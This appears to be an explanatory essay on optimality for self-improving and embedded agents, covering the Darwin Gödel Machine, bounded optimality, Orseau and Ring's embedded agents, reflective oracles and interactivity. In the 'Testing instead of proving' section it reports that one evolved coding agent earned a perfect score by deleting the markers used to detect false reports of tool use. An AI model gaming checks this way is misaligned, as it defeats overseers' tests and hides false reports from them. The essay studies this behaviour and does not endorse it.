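A Gödel agent always exists when there are finitely many agents and scores are bounded. If there are infinitely many agents, some are still near-optimal by this standard, since for any margin, however small, some agent's worst loss is within that margin of the smallest possible. Zimmermann and colleagues do not show how to construct such an agent, and they leave open the exact connection with Schmidhuber's machine.

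The standard depends on the set of agents, as in complaint (c). Adding a specialist that scores 20 in the first environment and 0 in the second raises the generalist's largest loss from 4 to 13. The generalist is then no longer the Gödel agent, although its own scores have not changed.

### Testing instead of proving

In practice, nobody can prove that most changes to a modern AI system will help, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that reading an agent's code does not establish what it can do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore test each change on programming tasks.

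Each agent in their system consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software around the model: its instructions, its tools and the procedure for using them. The agents rewrite the scaffold but not the model. The main experiment starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit whole files. The system then produces 80 new agents, two or four at a time depending on the set of tasks. For each new agent, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another language model reads a record of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement, the parent writes it into its own code, and the system tests the result. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. About half of the new agents met this condition.

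The chance that the system picks an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the agent's score and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has nine children has a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of them and has no children has almost the same weight, 0.047. The system thus keeps returning to agents that look poor but that it has hardly explored. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, included two that scored lower than their own parents.

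Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The table gives the percentage of tasks the best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
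| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive clearly matters, but the evidence for recursive improvement, in which better agents make better changes, is weaker. When the starting agent made all the changes, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot. Running this version on SWE-bench cost about $10,000, compared with about $22,000 for the full system, so some of the full system's advantage may come from the extra spending.

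Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is smaller on the complete benchmark, where the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of tasks and the starting agent 14.2 per cent. Gains often shrink in this way when the best agent is chosen by its score on a small sample, here 50 tasks.

The value of a scaffold also depends on the model it uses. When Zhang and colleagues gave both scaffolds a newer model, the best one solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the starting one solved 19 per cent. On Polyglot, the best scaffold's lead shrank to little more than one percentage point with either of two other models.

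Tests can also reward the wrong thing. In a side experiment, the system had to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false reports. Schmidhuber's machine could fail in a similar way if its utility function described the goal badly, but it would still have to prove that the trick would increase utility.

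### Later versions

The original system assumes that an agent with a higher test score will also be better at modifying itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from 2025, instead rates an agent by how well its line of descendants performs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Both machines evaluate a change by what it leads to, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof about the future, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate a line's prospects from the descendants it has already tested.

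Zhang and colleagues' agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, and they rely on a separate model to suggest improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the procedure for generating improvements into the same program as the agent, so the agent can rewrite both. It still explores from an archive in the same way as the original system. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which adds an agent to review the coding agent's work and evolves the two together. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

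Scores have risen since the original experiment. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent for two later systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench. These systems used different models, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from better self-improvement.

### What a score curve can show

Zhang and colleagues plot the best score so far against the number of agents produced. This curve cannot fall, and it would rise for a while even if the system picked scaffolds at random from a fixed collection, as in the sampling model. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the system is getting better at improving itself.

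A flattening curve is also hard to interpret. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) starts from the fact that total gains on a bounded score cannot exceed the gap between the starting score and the maximum. An agent that starts at 20 per cent can gain a full percentage point at most 80 times. Its gains must eventually shrink towards zero, even if its abilities keep growing in ways that the tasks do not measure.

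Suppose an agent's ability starts at 1 and doubles every ten rounds. Half of the tasks require an ability of 8 or less, and the rest require at least 1,000. The score reaches 50 per cent by round 30 and stays there until about round 100, while the agent's ability rises more than a hundredfold. If the agent had stopped improving at round 30, a run of 80 rounds would have produced the same score curve.

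The fixed model may also impose a limit below 100 per cent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that rewriting the scaffold can bring an agent closer to such a limit but cannot raise it, though they assume the limit exists. Zhang and colleagues' results provide some weak evidence for one. A scaffold that human experts designed for the same model solved 51 per cent of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, almost the same share as the best evolved agent. But the similarity could be a coincidence, and Zhang and colleagues say they do not know whether a longer run would bring further gains.

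Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also had an agent revise its own solutions to 55 real programming problems. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero, but the remaining problems were fewer and harder. In separate records of software development, programmers also changed less code with each saved version, even before they had AI tools, so levelling off does not show that a fixed model is the cause. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure how many problems the agent can solve at least once in many attempts, but they have not run it.

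A more direct test of recursive improvement would give an early agent and a late agent the same starting scaffold and budget, then compare how well their improved scaffolds perform on new tasks. If the late agent's scaffolds were consistently better, the ability to improve scaffolds would have grown, whatever the original curve looked like.

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. This would remove the fixed upper limit, but a score of 50 per cent early in the run would mean something different from the same score later. Researchers could still compare early and late agents by running the old ones, which the archive keeps, on the new tasks.

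## Optimality defined for an agent that is part of its world

A Gödel machine compares each rewrite with what its current proof searcher would find later, and Zhang and colleagues' coding agents improve from whatever program they start with. Neither method identifies the best starting program. Several theorists have defined optimality for embedded agents by choosing a set of candidates that is guaranteed to have a best member. The value of such a definition depends on what the set contains and how much computing power it assumes.

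### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a replacement for perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility over all possible rules for turning observations into actions, as if thinking took no time. No chess program can play that way under tournament rules. As *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* explains, a program that searches the whole game would eventually choose the right move, but it would lose on time long before that. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over programs:

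$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here M is the machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs the program l, so slow thinking lowers V. Like the chess computer with its million programs, a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them has the highest V. The utility function describes what the designer wants, and the best program need not contain it.

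For example, an agent might have three rules for choosing an action. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and finds an action worth 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and finds one worth 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and finds one worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent takes the best action it has found, or gets nothing if no rule has finished. If thinking took no time, the agent would get 0.7. With these running times, using only the slow rule gives an average of 0.21, because it finishes before the deadline 30% of the time. Running the fast rule and then the medium one gives an average of 0.25, and no other program made from these rules does better.

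An agent can also approach this optimum by discovering its rules through practice and estimating how good each one is. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate is within δ of the truth, the resulting program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the best one. For some types of rule, enough practice makes both errors arbitrarily small with high probability. But the machine and the source of practice problems have to stay the same.

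Now suppose the machine becomes twice as fast. Running the fast rule and then the medium one is worth 0.375 instead of 0.25, but running only the slow rule is worth 0.455. An agent that keeps its old program does better than before but is no longer optimal. This is the simplest case of complaint (c), that the standard changes with the agent.

Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, with some fixed increase in the machine's speed, it would match or beat any other program's performance on the original machine, at least in sufficiently complex environments. For the three rules, they construct a program that prepares for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. On a machine four times as fast, this program is worth about 0.55, more than twice the value of the best program on the original machine. But the best program for the faster machine is worth about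 0.58. So an agent that keeps speeding up its hardware can do better than every program on its old machine and still do worse than the best program on its new one.

### When the world runs the agent

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), interpret bounded optimality as already covering programs that rewrite themselves, because such a program is still one of the programs the machine can run. But the machine is outside the environment, so nothing in the world can damage the agent or improve its hardware. Orseau and Ring bring the machine into the world in two steps.

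They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can overwrite both, but still let an outside device with unlimited computing power run the code. Even so, no agent can do well in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that detects its code and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent a full point at each step. This environment only has to read the agent's code, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's adversarial environment had to run it to predict the agent's actions. An optimum must therefore depend on which environments are likely.

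Orseau and Ring then remove the outside device. The environment now does the agent's computing, much as physics runs a brain, and the agent is just a region of the environment. The best agent is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

In this formula, π₁ is the starting program and πₜ is whatever occupies the agent's place at step t. ρ gives the probability that the environment produces πₜ, given the agent's past states. The utility u of each history lies between 0 and 1, and the weights γ add up to 1, so no program can have a value above 1. The starting program may have at most l̃ bits, but later states can be any size.

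Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple fixed rules. The designer fills in a small square, which is the agent, and the rest of the grid may start in any state. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. To survive, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings, and it may drift far from its original cells.

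The maximisation covers only the starting program. The sum over later states is an average over what the environment may do and involves no further choices. Orseau and Ring accept this, and say that only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

The definition also avoids Emmy's problem of working out what would have happened if she had acted differently. It scores each starting program by what would happen if that program were placed in the environment, and the highest-scoring program reasons about itself only as much as doing so improves its score. But the theorist who applies the formula has a function from options to outcomes, which Emmy lacked.

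### Three beginnings

Suppose a designer can choose among three short programs. The steady program never changes and has a utility of 0.5 at every step. The fragile program has a utility of 1 until the environment destroys it, and the chance of that is 20 per cent after each step. The growing program doubles its memory at every step, and its utility is 0, then 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The table gives their values for two ways of discounting later steps.

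| Starting program | Value if each weight is 0.9 times the last | Value if each weight is 0.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fragile | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Growing | 0.82 | 0.33 |

A patient designer should choose the growing program, and an impatient one should choose the fragile program. Each designer has a best choice even though the growing program will have about a trillion times its original memory after 40 doublings.

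An optimum exists even if the agent can grow, contrary to the claim that growth rules one out. With a limit of 10 bits, there are only 2,047 possible starting programs, counting the empty one. Each has a value between 0 and 1, so either one is best or several tie for best. The formula already accounts for everything a program might later become, including tools it might build and minds it might turn into. Growth does make the values harder to calculate.

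Raising the length limit adds candidate programs, so the best value can only rise or stay the same. Since it cannot exceed 1, it must level off, and some finite length is enough to come within a hundredth of what any longer program could achieve. Orseau and Ring need the limit because without it the best program might be infinitely long.

The bound on utility is harder to give up. If utility can double at every step, like the rewards in one version of the button machine, two programs may both have infinite totals, and the formula cannot rank them. Anyone who thinks a growing mind's achievements have no upper limit will object to the bound. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that definitions of artificial intelligence should use only finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. This would exclude unbounded utility from the start.

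### What the ranking leaves out

A defender of the growth argument can accept all this and answer that the formula ranks starting designs from outside but doesn't give the agent a ceiling to approach during its life. Suppose the growing program's utility is 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of kinds of problem it can solve. To match the utilities in the example, N must double at every step, from 1 to 2 to 4. After 40 doublings, the utility is within a trillionth of its maximum, while N is still doubling. Both descriptions are correct, and Kaarel makes the same distinction between the best starting design and a ceiling on skill in the remark about the best artifact of a given size.

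Given a length limit and bounded value, the reply therefore refutes complaint (a), that no best option exists. The formula never compares the agent's later states with alternatives, so the reply does not address complaint (b), that the gap between the agent and the best option never shrinks.

One could add such a comparison by asking, at each later step, which program of at most the agent's present length would do best in its place. There would be 2,047 candidates for an agent of 10 bits, about 2.1 million for one of 20 bits, and about 2.2 trillion for one of 40 bits. The program that ranked first originally might not stay near the top. It might have been the best starting program because it gains memory quickly, yet waste most of that memory. The designer would then have made the best possible choice, even though the agent falls further and further behind what its hardware could do.

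Finding the best agent under this definition takes more computing power than running it. The environment runs the agent, so the agent never needs more power than its world contains. But to find the best agent, someone must compare every candidate's expected utility over endless futures. Orseau and Ring say that a simpler version of the definition is uncomputable, although the agent that solves it is computable. They also concede that we know far too little about ρ, the rules of our own universe, to solve the equation.

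### Can an arg max define an embedded agent?

A participant in an internet forum discussion questioned this whole approach, considering definitions in the style of AIXI, which score every agent in a set and call the highest scorer ideal. The participant argued that an embedded agent should be able to reason correctly about where it came from. Listing and scoring all possible agents would take far more resources than the environment contains. The agent should therefore conclude that it is a messy physical system produced by a messy process, and that it is very unlikely to be the exact maximum of a neat mathematical function. This reasoning seems sound, but its conclusion is false for the agent that the definition picks out.

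The participant called the argument handwavy and took it to suggest that physical agents are at best good enough. If so, theorists would do better to study the realistic processes, such as evolution or training, that produce good enough agents.

Another participant objected that this underestimates how rich an environment can be. Mathematically, an environment can have unlimited memory and time, or even devices that answer questions no program can answer. Such an environment could carry out the whole search and contain the winner, just as a large computer can search through many small programs and then run the best one. An embedded agent could then be both ideal and right about its origin.

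The objection is correct about some possible worlds, but an agent in a world like ours could not use it. A simpler reply works in any world. An arg max identifies the winner of a comparison, however that winner came to exist. The tallest tree in a forest did not grow because somebody measured all the trees, and the best program of a given size could come from evolution or a programmer's lucky guess. An agent can therefore correctly believe that no exhaustive search produced it, and would err only by becoming certain that it is not the best.

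It would still be right to consider this unlikely. If a process picks one of a million programs at random and only one is best, it has a one in a million chance of picking the best and a one in a hundred chance of picking one of the top 1 per cent. As in the sampling model, a few hundred picks will very probably include one of the top 1 per cent. The argument is therefore a reason to expect near-optimal agents rather than exactly optimal ones, but it does not undermine the definition. It also assumes that the ideal agent has accurate beliefs about its origin. In Orseau and Ring's ranking, an agent with a false belief about its origin could still come first if the belief never affected its utility.

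A third participant compared an ideal agent to the number π, which a calculator or a brain can approximate without containing it. On this view, the ideal agent is an abstract object outside the world, and the physical agent tries to find better ways to approximate it. This raises nostalgebraist's dispute again, because the physical agent can use the ideal only if it helps the agent choose between practical methods.

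### An oracle for agents that reason about each other

Some theorists have worked out in detail what an environment with such powerful devices would be like, starting with agents that have to predict one another. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has a copy of the other's code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, both simulations go on forever. Perfect prediction is impossible anyway, because the player about to lose would switch.

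*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

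The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answered yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should have answered no. If it answered yes less than half the time, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should have answered yes. A consistent oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle is consistent for all such programs at once.

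An agent can then make a decision with a single question. Suppose action 0 has a utility of 0.8 and action 1 has a utility of 0.6. The agent describes a program E that outputs 1 with the probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.6-0.8+1}{2}=0.4$$

and asks whether this probability is above one half. The answer is no, so it takes action 0. The method also works when the utilities depend on other agents who are using the oracle in the same way, because the agent never has to simulate them. With more than two actions, it compares them one pair at a time.

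When several of these agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. For example, two drivers may both keep left or both keep right, and there is a suitable oracle for each outcome.

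These agents are optimal when each responds in the best way to what the others do, but this may leave them all badly off. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so optimal agents both defect and each get 0.2.

### Learning in unknown games

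The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues know which game they are playing. An agent that has to learn about its opponents needs beliefs that give some probability to what the opponents really do. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, and it is hard to arrange. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow, and uses the list to work out its own best policy. The second agent's best policy may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it changes the first agent's beliefs and may change its best policy, which may then be missing from the second agent's list.

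Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to build a set of policies that avoids this. The set contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose beliefs cover the whole set. They prove that certain agents using Thompson sampling can learn to play any computable game, even if they do not know its rules at first. For any margin, however small, the probability that an agent's policy is within that margin of its best response goes to 1.

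This removes a limitation of AIXI, whose hypotheses don't include a world with two AIXI agents. The computing power required is still far beyond any real machine. The policies are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can't, in general, determine how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues present the oracle as a conceptual tool for solving a problem in game theory.

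Reflective oracles also do little to answer the growth argument, because agents that use them have no room to grow. They choose from the same finite list of actions at every step, and each can already reason about anything in its world. In the model of Fallenstein and colleagues, the laws of physics may themselves use the oracle, so agent and world are equally powerful from the start. The model also supplies a function from each possible action to its consequences, so the agent does not have to construct one, as Emmy does.

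### Agents that predict their own actions

In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which describes an embedded Bayesian agent. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which weighs hypotheses about its environment, an embedded one weighs hypotheses about whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's own actions as well as what it will observe. The agent therefore learns something about its universe by observing its own actions.

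Suppose λ stands for a universe, h for the history so far, a for an action and e for what the agent observes next. The agent's prediction is

$$\beta(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h,a)\;\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

where w is the weight that the agent gives to each universe. An ordinary agent would use weights that depend only on the history before the action. Here they also depend on the action, because some universes predicted it better than others. The optimal policy, called the embedded best response, is the one with the highest value according to these predictions.

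An embedded agent and an ordinary agent can choose differently in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its opponent is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise expects the opponent to choose at random. It should expect a 95 per cent chance that the opponent cooperates if it cooperates itself, and a 5 per cent chance if it defects. With the payoffs used here, the expected value is 0.57 for cooperating and 0.24 for defecting, so the embedded agent cooperates. It would do so whenever the chance of facing a copy was above about 43 per cent. An ordinary agent defects because it holds the opponent's behaviour fixed while it compares its own actions.

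Philosophers disagree about which agent is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. These are reasons to study such agents, but they do not settle which theory is correct. Because the two theories recommend different actions here, an embedded agent has no agreed optimum even though its options are fixed.

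Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent gives every possible history a nonzero probability, which avoids the division by zero in the puzzle of the five-dollar and ten-dollar notes. To satisfy this assumption, it is enough for the agent to give some probability to one universe where everything happens at random.

### Getting closer by predicting oneself

If the agent's beliefs give some weight to the true universe, its predictions become accurate over time, including those about its own actions. But the true universe contains the agent, so if the agent had started with different beliefs, it might have acted differently, and a different universe would have been the true one. In Lattimore and Hutter's setting, by contrast, the world the agent has to learn about does not depend on its beliefs.

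Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that approaches optimal planning without planning far ahead. At each step, it predicts the result of taking each action and then behaving as it expects to, and it chooses the action with the best predicted result. At first, this improves only slightly on its expected behaviour. But the agent learns to expect such improvements from itself, so its predictions come to include them and it can improve further. An agent that plans five steps ahead, and has learned to expect this of itself, in effect plans ten steps ahead, and later further still. Under further assumptions about its beliefs, it comes to act like an agent that plans over an unlimited future.

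This agent approaches an optimum that depends on its own beliefs. When several embedded agents interact, they approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its beliefs. The learning guarantee covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, so the agent can remain wrong about actions it doesn't take, much as AIXI can when it stops exploring. Reaching an equilibrium that is optimal in fact, rather than according to the agents' beliefs, requires additional conditions.

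The full theory gives some weight to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones. Doing this consistently requires either a reflective oracle or a new ideal predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and offer the result as an ideal standard for agents that learn among other agents.

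In this theory, the agent is embedded in what it predicts but has no limited hardware of its own. Its list of possible actions is finite and fixed, and its best response may require planning over an unlimited future. A faster processor would be worthless to it. Hibbard thinks real embedded systems need a way to evaluate increases in their own computing resources, and he proposes that they use a model of themselves to do so. Orseau and Ring's formula includes the benefits of a faster processor in the value of the starting program, but that program must work out whether to build one.

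## An agent simulated inside an environment larger than itself

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues weigh hypotheses about whole universes, which takes far more memory than any real agent has. A real agent is smaller than its world because it has to fit inside it along with everything else. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, start from this difference in size. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, and his former student Khurram Javed called this idea the big world hypothesis in 2024. As quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Sutton and Javed conclude, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that an agent has only an approximate picture of the world and must keep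 updating it.

### Adapting instead of settling

Suppose the two-button machine works through a list of a million entries, each naming the button that will give a full point on each of the next 100 presses. The entries follow no pattern, and the list repeats when it ends. An agent with one bit of memory cannot store the list. If it always presses the same button, it averages about 0.5 points per press. If it remembers which button last gave a point, and switches whenever a press gives none, it loses one point each time the rewarded button changes. That happens about once in 200 presses, so it averages 0.995.

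The list stays the same, but to the small agent the machine seems to keep changing. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes big worlds in the same way. In 2007, Sutton and two colleagues took a task that did not change and compared an agent that kept tracking it with one designed to converge. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that the tracking agent sometimes did better.

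An agent with a little over a million bits of memory could copy the list on the first round, then collect every point and have nothing more to learn. So if endless adaptation depends on the agent being small, a larger agent may eventually stop adapting. According to *Embedded World-Models*, an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung calls a learning problem a "small world" if it has far fewer possible states than the agent's memory can handle, and a "big world" otherwise, so adding memory can turn a big world into a small one. The best way to learn is almost Bayesian in small worlds and very different in big ones.

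The world's regularity matters as well as its size. If the list alternated between the buttons, eight binary digits would be enough, with one to record the current button and seven to count to a hundred. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which predicts that larger neural networks will converge on similar, simple explanations of their data. If that is right, an agent might learn the rules behind the world once and have little need to adapt afterwards.

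Researchers have often addressed the objection by capping the agent's memory, computing power or energy. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider such caps arbitrary and often hard to enforce. A cap also prevents the agent from benefiting from extra capacity, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They therefore describe a kind of world that no agent can outgrow, because the agent is always a finite part of it.

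### An automaton on an endless grid

They call this world a universal-local environment. It is universal because it can carry out any computation a computer can. It is local because the same rule applies everywhere, and what happens next in any small region depends only on that region and its immediate surroundings.

The Game of Life, which Orseau and Ring also used, has both properties. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Its state two steps ahead also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, which makes 24 surrounding cells in all. For k steps, the number is (2k + 1)² − 1, which is 440 for ten steps and 40,400 for a hundred. An agent therefore needs to know about more of the grid to predict further ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues use the Game of Life only to show that such environments exist, and do not suggest programming an agent in it.

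The agent is an automaton, a simple machine that occupies a finite set of cells. Some cells hold its input x, some its output y, and the rest its internal state θ. Two fixed rules run it:

$$y_t=\pi(x_t;\theta_{t-1}),\qquad \theta_t=u(x_t;\theta_{t-1})$$

The first rule chooses an output and the second updates the internal state. In an ordinary learning program, θ would be the adjustable numbers in a neural network and u would be the learning method. The world's own dynamics carry out both rules.

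Lewandowski and colleagues then assume that, during each of the automaton's steps, the outside world can affect its internal state only through its input cells. They prove that the automaton is then equivalent to an ordinary policy with a memory, and its surroundings to a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only part of the state. The process has countably many states, meaning that they can all be listed in an endless sequence, because each state has only finitely many cells that are not blank.

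The assumption excludes some of the difficulties of embedded agents. In Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded model, the environment can overwrite the agent's program, whereas here a glider can affect the agent's memory only through its inputs. The rules π and u and the number of internal cells also stay fixed. The agent can still change its behaviour completely, since its memory might hold a program that it rewrites, but it can't add hardware. The theorem thus recovers the separation between agent and world, except that the agent now has a finite memory, unlike its world.

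### Why more memory never removes the limit

An agent with ten internal cells that are each on or off has 1,024 possible internal states. If its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot produce a pattern with a longer period. Ten more cells raise the limit to about a million. Every finite agent has such a limit, and the grid can always compute patterns with longer periods.

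Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further restrictions. An automaton has a minimum size, so it cannot observe or change arbitrarily small parts of its world. One step of the automaton may also take several steps of the world, so the world may change faster than the agent can follow.

None of this yet shows that the agent should keep learning. On the original two-button machine, "always up" is optimal and requires no memory, even if the machine stands on an infinite grid. A larger world contains more things the agent cannot do, but they matter only if its goal depends on them. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore had to choose a suitable goal to get a problem in which every agent benefits from more capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

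### Interactivity

They call this goal interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, written 𝕂(x), which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that outputs x. 𝕂(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. An agent's behaviour here means its inputs and outputs together. If p is its behaviour so far and f is its behaviour over the next T steps, then its interactivity is

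$$\mathbb{I}_T=\mathbb{K}(f)-\mathbb{K}(f\mid p)$$

The first term measures how complex the agent's future behaviour is, and the second measures how complex it still is given the agent's past. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but follows from past behaviour.

Suppose an agent's last 1,000 button presses followed no pattern, so the shortest way to describe them is to list them. The table compares three ways to continue and leaves out the short instructions that every program needs.

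| Next 1,000 presses | Complexity (bits) | Complexity given the past (bits) | Interactivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new list without a pattern | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The last 1,000 presses again | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continually adaptive behaviour. They call this a thesis because it is speculative and philosophical. An agent scores zero on interactivity if it does the same simple thing forever or behaves unpredictably.

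They also prove that the greatest interactivity an agent can achieve depends on its capacity C:

$$\alpha C-c\;<\;\max\,\mathbb{I}_T\;\le\;C+c$$

Here α is a fraction below 1 and c is a constant. The lower limit comes from an agent that uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to search all possible futures for a good one. With α at 0.1, and ignoring the constant, an agent with 1,000 bits of capacity can achieve between 100 and 1,000 bits of interactivity, and one with 10,000 bits can achieve between 1,000 and 10,000. There is a best score for each size, but larger agents can achieve higher ones. This is complaint (c), that the standard changes with the agent. If the comparison set included agents of every size, complaint (a) would hold too, because no agent would be best.

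This result has two limitations. A list of 1,000 presses on two buttons never takes much more than 1,000 bits to describe, so if an agent looks only that far ahead, its interactivity has a ceiling, however much memory it gains. The horizon T, or the number of buttons, has to grow with the agent. The upper limit also seems to require that the agent produce its own inputs. A world could repeatedly send a tiny agent the same patternless list of 1,000 signals. Since inputs count as behaviour, this agent's interactivity would be almost 1,000 bits, far above its capacity.

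The third row of the table raises a more basic problem. An agent that repeats one patternless list of 1,000 presses forever keeps an interactivity of almost 1,000 bits. It needs to store only the list and its place in it, so it comes close to the maximum for its size, although nobody would say it was learning. Lewandowski and colleagues say that an automaton has stopped learning when its internal state stops changing. By that standard, neither the repeating agent nor a running clock ever stops learning, because their internal states keep changing.

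### A predictor that learns and a copy that does not

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. They give the agent a predictor, which learns to forecast the agent's future inputs and outputs, with later ones discounted. Before each action, the agent uses a model to simulate its next T steps and compares two copies of the predictor along the way. One copy stays frozen and the other keeps learning. The new measure is the difference between their squared errors:

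$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T\approx\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big[\,\underbrace{\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1})}_{\text{frozen copy}}-\underbrace{\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1})}_{\text{learning copy}}\Big]$$

where δ is the prediction error and θ now stands for the settings of the predictor. The agent adjusts its policy slightly to increase this difference, takes one action, and updates the real predictor. It then repeats the procedure.

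As a simple example of how the score works, suppose the predictor predicts a single number, starting at 0, and the learning copy moves its prediction halfway towards each action it observes.

| Next four actions | Squared errors, frozen copy | Squared errors, learning copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 6.70 | −2.70 |

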